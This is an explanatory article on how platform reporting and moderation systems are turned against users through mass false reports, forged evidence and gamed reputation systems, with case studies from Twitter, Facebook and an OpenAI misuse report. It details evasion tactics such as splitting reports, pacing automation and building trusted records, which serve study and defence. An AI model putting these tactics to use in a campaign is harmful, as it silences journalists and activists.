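# How Abuse-Prevention Systems Are Turned Against the People They Protect

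## What does it mean for a safety system to be turned against its users?

Online platforms run systems to protect their users. Users can report abusive posts, moderators review the reports, software scans for prohibited material, and some services check a user's identity or age. AI companies run similar systems on their chatbots. All of these systems can also hurt the people they are meant to protect. An innocent user can lose an account because enemies reported it, a real report can go unread among hundreds of fake ones, or a record that a company kept for safety can reach someone who wants to harm the person it describes.

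Twitter (now X) ran into the problem within days of announcing a new rule on November 30, 2021. The company already forbade users to publish other people's phone numbers and addresses, and the new rule extended the ban to images. In the announcement, quoted in *Twitter’s New Photo-Removing, Anti-Doxxing Privacy Policy* (2021), Twitter promised to remove a photo or video once the person shown, or an authorised representative, reported that they had not consented to it. Twitter said that misuse of such images harms women, activists, dissidents and minorities most. It exempted public figures, large protests and newsworthy events.

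The next day a white nationalist on the messaging app Telegram published a list of nearly 50 Twitter accounts and urged his followers to report them under the rule (Harwell, *Far Right Is Using Twitter's New Rule Against Anti-Extremism Researchers*, The Washington Post). The advocacy group Human Rights First (2021) counted 48 names, including journalists, anti-racist activists and extremism researchers. One far-right activist shared search terms for finding old photographs to report. Another said he had filed more than 50 reports in a day.

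Some of these attempts succeeded. Twitter suspended Gwen Snyder, a researcher in Philadelphia, over a 2019 tweet that showed a mayoral candidate at a public rally alongside the Proud Boys, an extremist group. Snyder deleted the tweet because she expected an appeal to be slow or to fail, and Twitter admitted its error only after the Post asked. *Right-wing activists are openly 'weaponizing' Twitter's new private media policy* (Fung, 2021) describes two other cases. Twitter locked out a local reporter over his own footage of a protest in a shopping mall. An activist, Chad Loder, won an appeal over one tweet but lost the account again the same day, when someone reported that tweet again.

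That Friday Twitter acknowledged a wave of "coordinated and malicious" reports. According to Engadget's *Twitter mistakenly suspended users after extremists abused its private image policy*, the company admitted to suspending 12 journalists and researchers by mistake. That figure is best treated as a minimum, since it includes only the errors Twitter had admitted three days after the announcement. Twitter didn't say how many reports it received, so outsiders cannot calculate what share of them succeeded.

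In July 2013, Caroline Criado-Perez, who had campaigned to put a woman on an English banknote, was flooded with rape threats on Twitter. After a petition gathered more than 120,000 signatures, the company added a way to report individual tweets. Within weeks, white supremacists were using it to shut down feminists' accounts, according to *What is a flag for?* (Crawford and Gillespie, 2014).

### From detection to record

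Most protective systems handle a case in the same order: detection, decision, penalty, appeal and record.

Detection brings an item to the platform's attention, through either a user's report or software that marks the item. A report, also called a flag, is a complaint that a post or account breaks the rules. At an AI company, the software is often a misuse classifier, a model that scores prompts, outputs or whole accounts for signs of prohibited use. A false positive occurs when the software marks an innocent item or person as a violation. Identity verification, a related check at entry, ties an account to a real person or an age using a document, face scan or other record.

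Flagged items then wait in a moderation queue. Crawford and Gillespie explain that on most sites, a reviewer employed by the site or by a contractor looks at them first, and doubtful cases go to a policy team. The order of the queue depends partly on the category the reporter picked. In 2014, YouTube immediately reviewed anything users had reported as sexual content involving minors.

If the decision goes against the user, a penalty follows. A penalty here is any action against a user, such as a removed post, reduced visibility, a chatbot's refusal, a suspension, or a ban. An appeal asks the platform to reconsider, and by many accounts this stage works badly. MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* reports that when the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, took comments on account bans, many users wrote that they could not appeal or never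 received an explanation. People with a grievance are the most likely to write in, so we cannot tell from their comments how common the failure is.

The record remains after the case closes. It contains the report, the item, the outcome and details of the people involved. At an AI company, it also includes the conversation log, which consists of the stored exchanges between a user and the system and the associated account data. The company can use that log in a referral, which is a decision to tell the police about a user without having received a legal demand.

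Even a small record can reach the wrong person. In November 2014 Women, Action, and the Media (WAM!), a nonprofit, spent three weeks taking complaints of harassment on Twitter and passing the serious ones to the company. Matias, Johnson and colleagues (2015) later analysed the data in *Reporting, Reviewing, and Responding to Harassment on Twitter*, and noted in a footnote that WAM!'s automatic message to people facing harassment at first included the contact details of whoever had reported it. This accidentally disclosed reporters' details to people who, in many cases, did not know that anyone had filed a report. WAM! fixed the problem when someone pointed it out.

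### False input, exhaustion and reuse

Somebody who wants to turn such a system on a user can act at detection, at decision or on the record.

*False input* enters at detection, when someone sends the platform a signal to make it penalise a person who doesn't deserve it. The signal is usually a false report, which the sender knows is untrue or sends to silence the target. Mass reporting means many reports against one target, sent by a coordinated group or by software. It is one kind of brigading, in which a coordinated group targets a post, an account or a review system to change what happens to it. IFTAS's *Brigading*, a guide for volunteer moderators, also uses the word broadly, for rigged votes and floods of business reviews as well as reports. *Meta's Adversarial Threat Report* (Gleicher, 2021) separates the two terms, using "brigading" for mass commenting and posting that harasses or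 silences people, and "mass reporting" for joint efforts to get an account or post "incorrectly taken down".

*Exhaustion* interferes with how reviewers decide on reports. The sender submits more reports than reviewers can judge carefully, or reports that are unusually laborious or distressing to read. Even if reviewers reject all of them, users are harmed because real complaints are delayed and hurried reviewers penalise some people wrongly.

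In *reuse*, someone takes data that the system collected to protect users and uses it against them for another purpose. That someone may be a thief, an abusive former partner, a litigant, a police officer or the platform itself. Using data or a system beyond its original purpose is called function creep. Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, describes the change as "imperceptibly transformative", so that people notice it only after it has happened, if at all.

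In each of these cases, a person or institution deliberately uses the system to cause a harm that its rules and purpose, correctly applied, would not produce. Both the intent and the departure from the system's rules and purpose matter, because several ordinary complaints about moderation involve only one of them or neither.

An honest error harms a user just as much as deliberate misuse does, but nobody set out to use the system against them. For example, someone misreads a joke as a threat and reports it in good faith, or a tired reviewer presses the wrong button.

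With an over-strict rule, the platform applies the rule correctly, but the rule itself is bad. Twitter's case comes close to this. If the company had banned every image posted without consent, Snyder's suspension would have been correct enforcement of a foolish rule. But the rule exempted newsworthy events, and Twitter called the suspensions errors, so the case counts as false input. Techdirt's *Twitter Admits It Messed Up In Suspending Accounts Under Its New Policy* calls the standard for exemptions subjective and wide open to abuse. That seems right, because the vaguer the exemption, the harder it is to tell whether a given suspension resulted from false input or from an over-strict rule.

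Enforcement is not an abuse of the system merely because the target dislikes it. In June 2026 the Oversight Board upheld Meta's permanent ban of an account that had posted severe threats of violence against a journalist. In the same decision, summarised in its *Board Upholds Ban in First Accounts Case*, the Board raised due-process concerns about how Meta disables accounts in general. A platform can reach the right result through a poor procedure. Such a procedure is a fault and makes abuse easier, but the banned user was not a victim of abuse.

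### Three hard cases

Suppose a group agrees to report a post that really does break the rules because its members want to silence the author. Their reports are accurate, but the definition above awkwardly counts them as false because of their purpose. Even so, the system has not been turned against the author if the platform imposes the same penalty that one sincere report would have brought. Meta's word "incorrectly" leads to the same conclusion. The system has been turned against the author if the number of reports leads to a heavier penalty than the post deserves.

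Selective reporting is more troublesome. When thousands of people break a minor rule and only those with organised enemies are punished, each decision is correct but the pattern is unfair. Crawford and Gillespie recount a 2012 dispute in which critics accused a conservative group, Truth4Time, of coordinating reports against pro-gay groups on Facebook. One of its administrators denied this and said the group had formed because pro-gay activists were reporting its members' posts. Both sides may have been reporting real violations. IFTAS advises moderators to look for coordination and an intent to overwhelm, and not to go by numbers alone. That helps to distinguish a campaign from spontaneous anger, but it doesn't show whether the post broke a rule, and plenty of legitimate protest is coordinated too. Evelyn Douek, a Harvard scholar of platform governance quoted in Inquirer Technology's *FB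 cracks down on harmful real networks, using playbook against fakes*, said that problematic behaviour often "will look very close to social movements".

Next, suppose a government sends a platform lawful requests to remove posts by its critics. The requests may be outrageous, but they are not false input if the government identifies itself and cites a law that does forbid the posts. The fault is in the law, so better screening of reports would not help the critics. By contrast, Gleicher describes a network in Vietnam, removed by Meta in 2021, whose members used real and duplicate accounts to file hundreds and sometimes thousands of complaints against critics of the government. They used the ordinary reporting tools and alleged violations that the critics had not committed. According to Radio Free Asia's *Facebook removes accounts targeting critics of Vietnam's government*, Hanoi responded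 by referring to "anti-state" actors. Even if Vietnamese law did condemn those critics, the complaints were still false, because they accused the critics of breaking Facebook's rules.

Some arrangements fall in between. By 2014 YouTube had given a counter-terrorism unit of London's Metropolitan Police "super flagger" status, which let it report up to 20 videos at a time. When the unit reports a video this way, it is asking YouTube to apply its own rules, not serving a legal order. The unit would be turning the system against users if it knowingly reported videos that broke no rule, but Crawford and Gillespie's account gives no sign that it did.

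In the last case, a classifier errs without anyone attacking it. In June 2025 Meta suspended thousands of Facebook groups. *Facebook Group admins complain of mass bans* mentions a family-friendly Pokémon group with nearly 200,000 members, which received a notice that its title referred to "dangerous organizations". Swipe Insight's *Meta working to fix mass bans hitting Facebook Groups globally* (2025) reports that Meta blamed a technical error and had not confirmed users' suspicions of faulty AI moderation. On that evidence, the suspensions were only false positives. It would become a case of false input if someone learned what triggers the classifier and got an innocent group to trigger it.

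A person locked out of an account may be unable to tell whether someone abused the reporting system or the system made a mistake. DRF's *Board to Review for First Time Meta Approach to Disabling Accounts* (2026), a digital rights group's submission to the Oversight Board, says that Meta frequently and wrongly penalises journalists and human rights defenders, often over alleged child abuse material, violence or encouragement of self-harm. That pattern could result from false reports or from a classifier that mistakes coverage of violence for violence.

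### What a single report tells the platform

A platform can learn little from a report about why someone sent it. Crawford and Gillespie call the flag a thin form of communication. On Vine, a short-video service of the time, a user flagged a video with one click and could not give a reason. Menus and text boxes let users say more, but someone making a false report can still hide their motive. People report each other as a prank between friends, to hurt a business rival, to settle a quarrel that began elsewhere, or as part of a bullying campaign, and Crawford and Gillespie think it is often impossible to tell these apart. In their opening example, several Facebook users reported a picture of two men kissing, taken from a British soap opera, as graphic sexual content. Facebook removed it, then restored it and apologised. Some of those users may have been sincerely shocked, while others may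 have wanted a gay image removed and picked the nearest category.

A lack of reports is no easier to interpret. Only a tiny fraction of viewers report anything, and those who do not may approve, may not care, or may think reporting is pointless.

Matias and colleagues drew up ten profiles of the people who used WAM!'s reporting form, and three describe people acting in bad faith. The false flagger reports an account to silence or intimidate its owner. The report troll poses as an invented harassment victim for as long as the reviewers keep answering. The spewer uses the form to threaten the reviewers. WAM!'s volunteers judged 277 of 594 tickets (47%) to be fake.

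A bot sent nearly 250 of those in a single day, while genuine reports never exceeded 45 in a day. Excluding that day, the fake share falls to roughly 8%. Neither figure measures the rate of false flagging alone, because the count combines all three kinds of bad faith, and the volunteers, who could not see Twitter's internal data, may have misjudged some tickets.

A further 27 accounts, 15% of all those named as targets, appeared in some reports as harassers and in others as targets. Matias and colleagues suggest that either these people were also harassing others or their harassers were filing false reports against them, but the reports alone were not enough to tell which.

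Requiring proof helps prevent false reports, but it can also exclude real victims. Twitter required the web address of each offending tweet and refused screenshots, which anyone can doctor. If a harasser published someone's home address and soon deleted the tweet, the victim had no evidence that Twitter would accept. WAM!'s reviewers believed this was why Twitter declined 13 of their requests over published private information and acted on only 7.

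Reports can still be useful. On Yahoo Answers, a question-and-answer site where human inspectors checked each report, *The Social World of Content Abusers in Community Question Answering* (2015) found that a reported post was very likely to break the rules, although Yahoo did not penalise users who reported wrongly. Users also caught half of the bad posts within ten minutes. The study relied on the inspectors' judgments, so a false report that fooled an inspector would count as valid. Still, a quiet site with few organised quarrels probably gets mostly honest reports. WAM! also received mostly honest reports on every day but one.

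## How does a false report lead to a penalty?

It is hard to tell a sender's motive from a single report, so platforms usually weigh it with other evidence, such as further reports, a software assessment of the post or the sender's history. Only some cases reach a human reviewer. A false report succeeds if it misleads the person or software deciding the case, or if software acts on the post before anyone looks at it.

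The large social networks publish only an outline of this process, but more detail is available about smaller systems. The documentation for Discourse, a program that runs many internet forums, explains how it handles reports, including the default settings. The game company Blizzard has described how its forum moderators work.

### Category, merging and rank

The sender first picks a category. Meta's *False news* explains that this choice helps the company send the report to the right place. According to a forum thread titled *Posts are hidden after a single flag*, Discourse can automatically hide a post reported as "off topic", "inappropriate" or "spam", but not one reported as "something else". Someone who wants a post hidden quickly therefore has a reason to report it as spam even if it isn't.

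Next, the platform may merge duplicate reports. King and Gotimer (2020), two Facebook managers, wrote in *How We Review Content* that automation helps the company act on identical reports so that its staff don't review the same thing repeatedly. Merging can also protect the target. Suppose reviewers remove an innocent post one time in twenty. If the platform merges twenty reports into one case, the post has a 5% chance of removal. If twenty reviewers judge the reports separately and err independently, the chance that at least one removes it is about 64%.

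In *Evaluating the Wisdom of Crowds in Assessing Phishing Websites*, Moore and Clayton studied 2007 records from PhishTank, where volunteers submit and vote on the addresses of suspected phishing sites (fake pages that trick people into giving up passwords). PhishTank did not merge duplicates. One gang's 3,260 domains accounted for 60% of all submissions, and 893 members cast 550,851 votes on them. Members correctly identified five addresses at one of these domains as phishing, then voted another harmless. That mistake favoured the guilty party, but repeated review can also produce mistakes against an innocent one. New reports also need to be merged with earlier ones after a case closes, or they can undo a successful appeal, as happened to Chad Loder on Twitter.

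The platform then ranks what is left. Meta's three main factors for deciding what its human reviewers see first are how severe the possible harm is, how fast the post is spreading, and how likely it is to break the rules. The number of reports and the sender's record are not on that list, although either could affect the estimate of likelihood. Meta's software settles some reports without human review, either by acting on the post or by leaving it alone. King and Gotimer wrote that the software may remove a post when it rates a violation as nearly certain, and that reviewers would be less likely to see minor reports about posts with few viewers. Axios' *Facebook's content-review black hole* (2023) describes how some reports get no review at all.

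This ranking probably makes false reports of minor violations less effective against little-known accounts. False reports of serious violations may be more effective, but that depends on whether the category the sender selects counts towards severity, which Meta's description leaves unclear.

### Hidden before review

Some systems impose a penalty before reviewing the reports. In Blizzard's *Mass flagging abuse*, a company representative explains that the forum hides a post and sends it to the moderators once reports reach a certain threshold. The representative also concedes that some people "try to weaponize the reporting system".

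Discourse weights each report by the sender's past accuracy and trust level, a rank that members earn by taking part in the forum. When the total passes a threshold set by the forum's administrators, the software hides the post. An administrator of the forum for OpenStreetMap, a collaborative mapping project, gives an example in *Details on flagging posts*. Three members had reported a post, but it was still visible. Two of them had poor records, and one was so inaccurate that the report added nothing to the total and only put the post in the moderators' queue. A fourth member's report then raised the total past the threshold, and the software hid the post.

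Newcomers have less protection. By default, one spam report from a member at trust level 3 or above hides a post by someone at level 0. If three members report a new user for spam and their combined score is high enough, the software blocks that user from posting until a moderator reviews the case. A post with 50 likes is hidden at the same threshold as any other.

On Discourse, the author can restore a hidden post immediately by editing it. If further reports hide it again, only a moderator can bring it back. If the author doesn't edit the post and no moderator steps in, Discourse deletes it after 30 days by default. An innocent author who sees nothing to correct could lose the post without anyone having judged it.

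Moderators who review a reported post may have enough information to recognise a campaign. Blizzard's moderators see who reported the post, the reason each person gave and each person's history of reporting. They can also see when one player has reported the same post with several game characters, which the forum treats as separate accounts. But by then the post is already hidden. Integrity Institute's *Reporting Mechanisms* recommends careful review before any action, because otherwise people can "trivially" use reports to take down their opponents' posts. The case for hiding first is that a threat or someone's home address does damage for as long as it stays up. A hidden post can also be restored, though the delay matters more for footage of an ongoing protest than for an essay.

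### The strike

If Meta decides that a post broke its rules, it removes the post and may record a strike against the account. According to Meta's *Taking down violating content*, the company may then restrict or disable the account, depending on the rule, the user's earlier violations and the number of strikes. A false report can therefore harm a user who already has several strikes more than a user who has none.

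Meta's *Counting strikes*, updated in April 2025, limits how long a violation can count against a user. Strikes expire after a year. For most violations, Meta doesn't count a strike if the post is more than 90 days old, and for more severe ones the limit is four years. If attackers searched for a target's old photographs to report, as far-right activists did on Twitter, Meta might still remove a post but usually wouldn't count a strike. These limits do little against the most serious accusations, because Meta can disable an account after a single violation if it is severe enough, such as posting child sexual exploitation material. One wrong decision in that category may be enough to get the target's account disabled.

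In these descriptions, Meta does not disclose whether ten reports carry more weight than one, whether any number of them triggers automatic action, or what share of penalties software imposes without a person's involvement. In 2018, Facebook refused to say how many strikes led to a suspension, so that people could not "game the system", according to MarTech's *Facebook’s content review policy*. That is a fair reason for secrecy, but it makes it even harder for suspended users to tell whether a reporting campaign or a classifier's mistake caused the suspension. Users have told the Oversight Board that Meta's decisions to disable accounts seemed automated, even on appeal. Engadget's *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling* reports that the Board suggested Meta tell users when it has used AI to penalise them.

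### What three reports are worth

Whether a threshold of three reports is reasonable depends on how often a post with three reports really breaks the rules. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the answer. It is easiest to use with odds:

$$\frac{P(V\mid R)}{P(I\mid R)}=\frac{P(V)}{P(I)}\times\frac{P(R\mid V)}{P(R\mid I)}$$

After a post receives a set of reports, the odds that it violates the rules equal the odds before the reports, multiplied by how many times more likely a violating post is to receive those reports than an innocent one.

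The figures in this example are invented. One post in 1,000 breaks the rules, so the starting odds of a violation are 1 to 999. Three people see each post, and each independently reports a violating post with probability 0.02 and an innocent one with probability 0.001. Each person is therefore 20 times as likely to report a violating post as an innocent one, so one report raises the chance of a violation from 0.1% to about 2%. A second report raises it to a little under 30%. Three reports multiply the odds by 20 × 20 × 20, or 8,000, which gives odds of 8,000 to 999 and a chance of about 89%.

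The table shows what would happen on a platform with a billion posts if a group also attacked one post in 10,000, innocent or not, by sending three reports against each.

| Source of the reports | Violating posts with three reports | Innocent posts with three reports | Chance of a violation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent viewers only | 8 | 1 | 89% |
| Independent viewers and the group | 108 | 99,901 | 0.1% |

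When the group is active, three reports barely change the chance of a violation. Even a less active group, making seven attacks per billion posts, would lower the 89% to about 50%.

A higher threshold is a weak remedy, because a group that can send three reports can often send thirty. Thirty reports that follow from one person's decision provide about as much evidence as that person's report alone. The three reports in the first row of the table are convincing because three people reached the same view separately, so a platform should give more weight to whether reports are independent than to how many there are.

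The number of people who saw the post and did not report it also matters. If another 300 people see the post in the first example and none reports it, the 89% falls to about 2.5%. Discourse's *Managing user reputation and flag priorities* lists the number of reports and the accuracy of their senders among its factors, but not the number of readers who saw the post and did not report it.

This calculation is based only on the reports. A reviewer who reads the post has much better evidence, so the calculation matters most where software acts on the number of reports before a reviewer sees the post.

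### Why people report, and what they expect

Reports can depend on one another without anybody lying. For *Cleaning Up the Streets*, Zhang, Montague and Jhaver (2023) interviewed 25 social media users who had recently reported something, most of them from marginalised groups. Several had done so because someone asked them to. One described a friend telling a group chat that a post was bothering them and asking everyone to report it. Most participants said they looked at the post and made up their own minds, but one admitted, "I might flag the post without even checking it." If ten friends report a post without checking it, all ten reports may reflect one person's judgment.

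The participants mostly reported what they themselves thought was wrong, and used the menu of categories to label an objection they already had. Few consulted the platform's rules. More than half thought that every user has a duty to report violations. They spoke of protecting children, relatives and other vulnerable people, and one compared reporting to picking up plastic bottles in the street. People with these motives can sincerely report a post that breaks no rule.

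Participants disagreed about what happens after a post is reported. A few were confident that software makes all the decisions. Most believed that people are involved somewhere, and one thought that moderators only check what the software has decided. Many believed that a post is more likely to come down the more reports it gets. One participant clicked "like" on offensive posts, hoping that they would go viral, draw more reports and force the platform to review them sooner. This might work, because Meta ranks posts for review partly by how fast they spread.

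Platforms give users little information that could correct such theories. PEN America's *Shouting into the Void*, a study written with the technology nonprofit Meedan, found that people who report abuse often don't know who will see their report, what stage it has reached, or why the platform made its decision.

None of Zhang and colleagues' participants admitted to misusing reports, though one had friends whose accounts were suspended after hostile people falsely reported them for spam. The researchers also screened applicants for thoughtful answers. The interviews show how people come to coordinate honest reports, but not how common that is, and they provide little evidence about people who report in bad faith.

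### Weighting the sender, and building a good record

Four participants wanted platforms to give priority based on a user's reporting history. Facebook was already doing something similar in 2018. In South China Morning Post's *Facebook is rating the trustworthiness of its users to fight fake news*, Tessa Lyons, a product manager at Facebook, says people commonly report a story as false because they disagree with it or want to hurt the publisher. Facebook therefore scored users' trustworthiness from zero to one, as one signal among thousands. According to The Next Web's *Facebook implements trust scoring for all users* (2018), the only criterion Lyons would name was a person's history of reports.

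*Leveraging the Crowd to Detect and Reduce the Spread of Fake News* (2017) presents Curb, an algorithm that chooses which stories to send to fact-checkers. Curb treats every user as equally good at spotting false stories, and the paper leaves robustness against hostile users to future work.

*Fake News Detection in Social Networks via Crowd Signals* (Tschiatschek, Singla and colleagues, 2017) addresses that problem with an algorithm called Detective. Each day it picks a few stories for an expert to check, then compares the expert's verdicts with what each user did to estimate how often the user reports fake stories and how often the user leaves genuine ones alone. To judge a new story, it uses Bayes' rule to combine these estimates with the actions of everyone who has seen the story, including those who did not report it. Detective also deliberately tests users whose reliability is uncertain.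 Tschiatschek and colleagues show that an algorithm that doesn't do this can rely on a mediocre user forever and never discover a perfect one.

A simulation tested Detective on a real network of 4,039 Facebook users. In one experiment, good users judged stories correctly 90% of the time and "spammers" got them wrong 90% of the time. Detective stayed effective even when spammers were the majority, while a version with fixed weights did worse as the share of good users fell. Detective could do this because someone who is reliably wrong is as informative as someone who is reliably right. Once the algorithm has identified a spammer, it treats a report from that person as evidence that the story is genuine.

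The simulated spammers never changed their behaviour, but a real attacker can report accurately for months before lying once. Each report from an account with a good user's record multiplies the odds that a story is fake by nine. Three such accounts could raise a genuine story's estimated chance of being fake from 20% to over 99%, ignoring the users who saw it and did not report it. Detective also assumes that users judge independently, which members of a coordinated group do not.

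An attacker may be able to build a good record with little effort. PhishTank's developers told Moore and Clayton that they weighted votes by each member's accuracy and first required a minimum of correct participation. But 97% of the submissions really were phishing, so an attacker could earn a reputation by voting "phishing" every time. A program could even do the voting, because the gang's addresses followed a recognisable pattern. Moore told Infosecurity Magazine's *Big phish-hunters make small tank vulnerable* that a crowd doing security work needs "a task which is not easily guessable". On a social network, an attacker could build a good record by reporting obvious spam, or by posting spam from one account and reporting it from another.

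Discourse considers only a member's last 100 reports, so that people can improve. The same rule lets an attacker clear old false reports from the record by filing 100 accurate ones. An attacker can skip this work by buying or stealing an aged account, one opened long before its use in an attack, which comes with its history and trust level. One of Zhang and colleagues' participants suggested giving more weight to people who spend more time on the platform, which would make aged accounts even more valuable. A false report that fools the moderator counts as accurate, so the sender's next report carries more weight.

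Stricter standards catch honest people too. Moore and Clayton calculated that if PhishTank had ignored everyone with more than 5% invalid submissions, it would have lost 44% of its submitters and 5% of its valid reports. The most active submitter also had the most invalid submissions, 578. Looking for members who make the same mistakes has a similar problem. The 161 members who voted mostly on disputed addresses overlapped with one another nearly 90 times more than expected by chance, but Moore and Clayton thought they were more likely to be well-meaning than conspiring. Even unanimous decisions were sometimes wrong, and they made up 12 of the 42 that PhishTank later reversed.

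Moore and Clayton suggested that a site under attack ignore the crowd and rely on trusted moderators. PhishTank could do this because its 25 moderators already cast 74% of the votes.

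## Who organises false reporting, and how often does it work?

The organisers of the best-documented false-reporting campaigns mostly recruited volunteers, ran fake accounts or used cheap software, and some forged evidence. These methods are simpler than spending months building a good record before sending one false report. Some organisers supported a government, one group apparently worked for the police, and others wanted money. Outsiders know far more about their methods than about their results, because attackers boast, targets seldom learn why a platform penalised them, and platforms publish little.

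### Shared lists of targets

On August 31, 2020, Facebook suspended a network run by people in Pakistan that had 453 Facebook accounts, 107 Instagram accounts, 103 pages and 78 groups. *Reporting for Duty* (Grossman, Ewald and colleagues, 2020) examines the part of it that Facebook shared with the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research centre. Since May, the network had been mass-reporting people it saw as hostile to Islam or to Pakistan's government and army. It also targeted Ahmadis, a religious minority that faces violence in Pakistan.

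Leaders appear to have picked the targets in private groups, some with only a handful of members. Administrators then posted the names in public groups, up to 80 profiles at a time, with links that opened Facebook's reporting form for each one. A video showed members how to open many links at once. One group told every member to keep at least two fake accounts for reporting and to write "Done" after each job. The most common accusations seem to have been hate speech and running a fake account. One post asked members to report a target's profile photos and cover photos separately, which may have stopped Facebook from merging the reports because each concerned a different item.

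Some members used Auto Reporter, a Chrome extension with more than 2,000 users. They pasted in a list of links and the extension filed the reports, pausing for a minute after every ten, presumably so that Facebook wouldn't notice the automation. Its Chrome store page carried a warning not to use it maliciously and a note that Facebook screens reports anyway. On Facebook, the developer said it was for reporting "anti-Islamic, anti-Pakistani" accounts.

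The network claimed more than 200 successes. Grossman and colleagues found 208 of its targets offline but could not tell whether the reports were the reason. Many had deliberately insulting false names, which broke Facebook's rules, so any report that did lead to a suspension may have been accurate. The Pakistan experts who worked on the study recognised none of the 208. Two better-known targets, the human rights activist Mohammad Jibran Nasir and an Ahmadi association, were still online.

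The figure of 208 is hard to interpret without the total number of accounts the network reported, which is unknown. Suppose it reported 4,000 accounts, and Facebook would have closed one in twenty of them over the same months anyway. Then about 200 would be offline even if the campaign had no effect. If it reported only 400, the campaign would be a much more likely explanation for the 208.

*The Insta-mafia* (Kayser-Bril, 2021), an investigation for the research group AlgorithmWatch, found a Pakistani group selling licences for a similar Chrome extension at $10. Its target list, updated about twice a month, named some 400 people and pages in forty countries. Most were Ahmadis, Baloch and Pashtun separatists, LGBTQ advocates, atheists, journalists or feminists. One of them, an atheist in Belfast, said Facebook had blocked hundreds of his posts over seven years. He did not know whether this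 group had ever reported him, because Facebook doesn't tell people who reports them.

The Vietnamese network that Meta removed in 2021 often accused its targets of impersonation. Members would change the name and gender on a fake account to match a critic of the government, then report the critic as the impostor. Gleicher does not say how many of these complaints led to a penalty, though Meta was well placed to count them, since it receives the reports and decides the outcomes. A few months earlier, the company had also removed a separate Vietnamese group called E47, which mobilised its members to report posts they disliked, according to BusinessWorld. Such groups are hard to police because, as Axios' *Activist movements drive misinformation mayhem* points out, members of political movements often act through their own real accounts.

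Facebook accused two non-profit organisations in Bangladesh, Don's Team and the Crime Research and Analysis Foundation (CRAF), of working together to report activists, journalists and religious minorities for invented violations, including nudity and terrorism (Gleicher and Dvilyanski, 2020, *Taking Action Against Hackers in Bangladesh and Vietnam*). CRAF's president dismissed the allegations, according to BenarNews' *Bangladesh*. Facebook also accused the groups of hacking accounts and, at least once, of taking over a page and disabling it. Victims could therefore have lost pages through false reports or hacking, and Facebook did not say how many were lost each way.

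### Forged proof

Before Tanzania's election of October 28, 2020, a network of Twitter accounts used American copyright law against critics of the ruling party. Stanford Internet Observatory's *The New Copyright Trolls* describes how the operators copied text or images from a critic's tweets onto websites and backdated the copies to make them seem older than the tweets. Fake accounts posing as Tanzanians or South Africans then complained to Twitter that the critic had stolen the material. The forgery was crude, and the source code of one page showed that it was last edited five days after its supposed publication date.

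One target was Kigogo, an anonymous whistleblower with nearly 400,000 followers. Kigogo told the BBC that the operators had copied more than 1,000 tweets onto three websites and sent Twitter more than 300 complaints (*Tanzania 'using Twitter's copyright policy to silence activists'*). Twitter suspended the account twice, for 12 days in all. To contest the complaints, Kigogo would have had to give Twitter an address and phone number, which it would pass to the complainant. Kigogo refused, believing that Tanzanian intelligence was behind the complaints and wanted to identify the account's owner. Such false complaints can force anonymous critics to choose between being silenced and revealing their identity to the complainant.

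Twitter restored the account after a journalist, Maria Sarungi Tsehai, wrote an open letter to its chief executive. In December 2021 Twitter announced that it had suspended the network of 268 accounts. Many had previously posed as Russians, and Twitter thought the operators might have outsourced part of the work to a Russian-speaking country. Nobody has shown that the Tanzanian government ran the network.

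Stanford Internet Observatory counts at least two activists whom Twitter suspended and later reinstated. The BBC mentions Kigogo and five other prominent accounts. Access Now, a digital rights group, said it had dealt with nine cases of copyright complaints against Tanzanian accounts, though some may not have ended in suspension. The evidence that the method worked is good, because Twitter reversed the suspensions and removed the network. Reinstatement makes the attack look less successful than it was, because a critic suspended for 12 days around an election is absent when it matters most.

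Attackers in Bangladesh reported living people as dead, a claim that needed even less support. Facebook turns the accounts of dead users into memorials and stops anyone from logging in. On January 18, 2022, it did this to the account of Taslima Nasrin, an exiled Bangladeshi writer who had lived for decades with death threats from Islamists. She recovered the account and lost it again within a day. Global Voices' *Concerted attacks against Bangladeshi activists on Facebook* (2022) lists several other critics of religion whose accounts Facebook memorialised that month. A group called the Bangladesh Civilian Force claimed responsibility and posted pictures of the memorial pages.

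Nasrin was alive, so the accusation was plainly false, whereas people can disagree about whether a post is hateful. Facebook had not explained what happened, so it is less certain how the group did it, or whether it did all of it. Users had to send photo identification to reverse the error, which is a problem for activists who write under another name. Famous people could recover their accounts more quickly. In 2021 someone had the Instagram account of Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, declared a memorial for an hour, according to the news organisation ProPublica.

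Global Voices also cites research by a journalist, Miraj Ahmed Chowdhury, on 40 Bangladeshi journalists, bloggers and activists whose accounts Facebook had disabled. He found that in most cases trolls had reported the profiles as fake. Of the 17 people he interviewed, over half said it had happened more than once. Because Chowdhury studied only people who had lost their accounts, his research cannot show how many others the trolls reported without success.

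### A police-linked operation in China

The most detailed account of a state campaign is OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), which describes a since-banned ChatGPT account that OpenAI linked to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement. The user mostly asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on what they called "cyber special operations" against dissidents and foreign critics. ChatGPT refused to help plan one of these, a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who has since become prime minister. About two weeks later, the user asked for help wording a status report on what was clearly the same campaign.

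According to these reports, one province alone had 300 operators, and the operations covered more than 300 foreign platforms. The user mentioned over 100 tactics, including ways to get dissidents' accounts taken down by triggering different platforms' automated enforcement.

One target was Hui Bo, a dissident who posts on X. According to the user, operators posted abusive replies to Hui's tweets, provoked him into arguing back, and then filed thousands of reports against his angry replies. They also created dozens of accounts that looked like his, so that people searching for him would find the copies. The table compares the user's claims about Hui and another target with what OpenAI could establish.

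| The user's claim | What OpenAI could establish |
| --- | --- |
| Operators provoked Hui and filed thousands of reports against his replies | OpenAI could not confirm whether or how anyone sent the reports |
| The campaign caused X to restrict Hui's account | The account carried a restriction on November 29, 2025, but OpenAI could not confirm the cause |
| Lookalike accounts displaced Hui in search results | The top results included many copies and not the real account |
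| More than 50 fake accounts harassed a pro-Taiwan user on X, and the campaign filed false reports | OpenAI could not match this to visible activity, and the account was still active on November 30 |
| AI-made "screenshots" accompanied some false reports as evidence | OpenAI could not match this to visible activity |

The user mentioned the screenshots only once, and OpenAI does not connect them to Hui. The user also passed on a security official's description of another tactic, in which operators tried to get something taken down by sending a social media platform counterfeit US county court papers. The official said the operators had not followed through on the attempt but that it showed potential.

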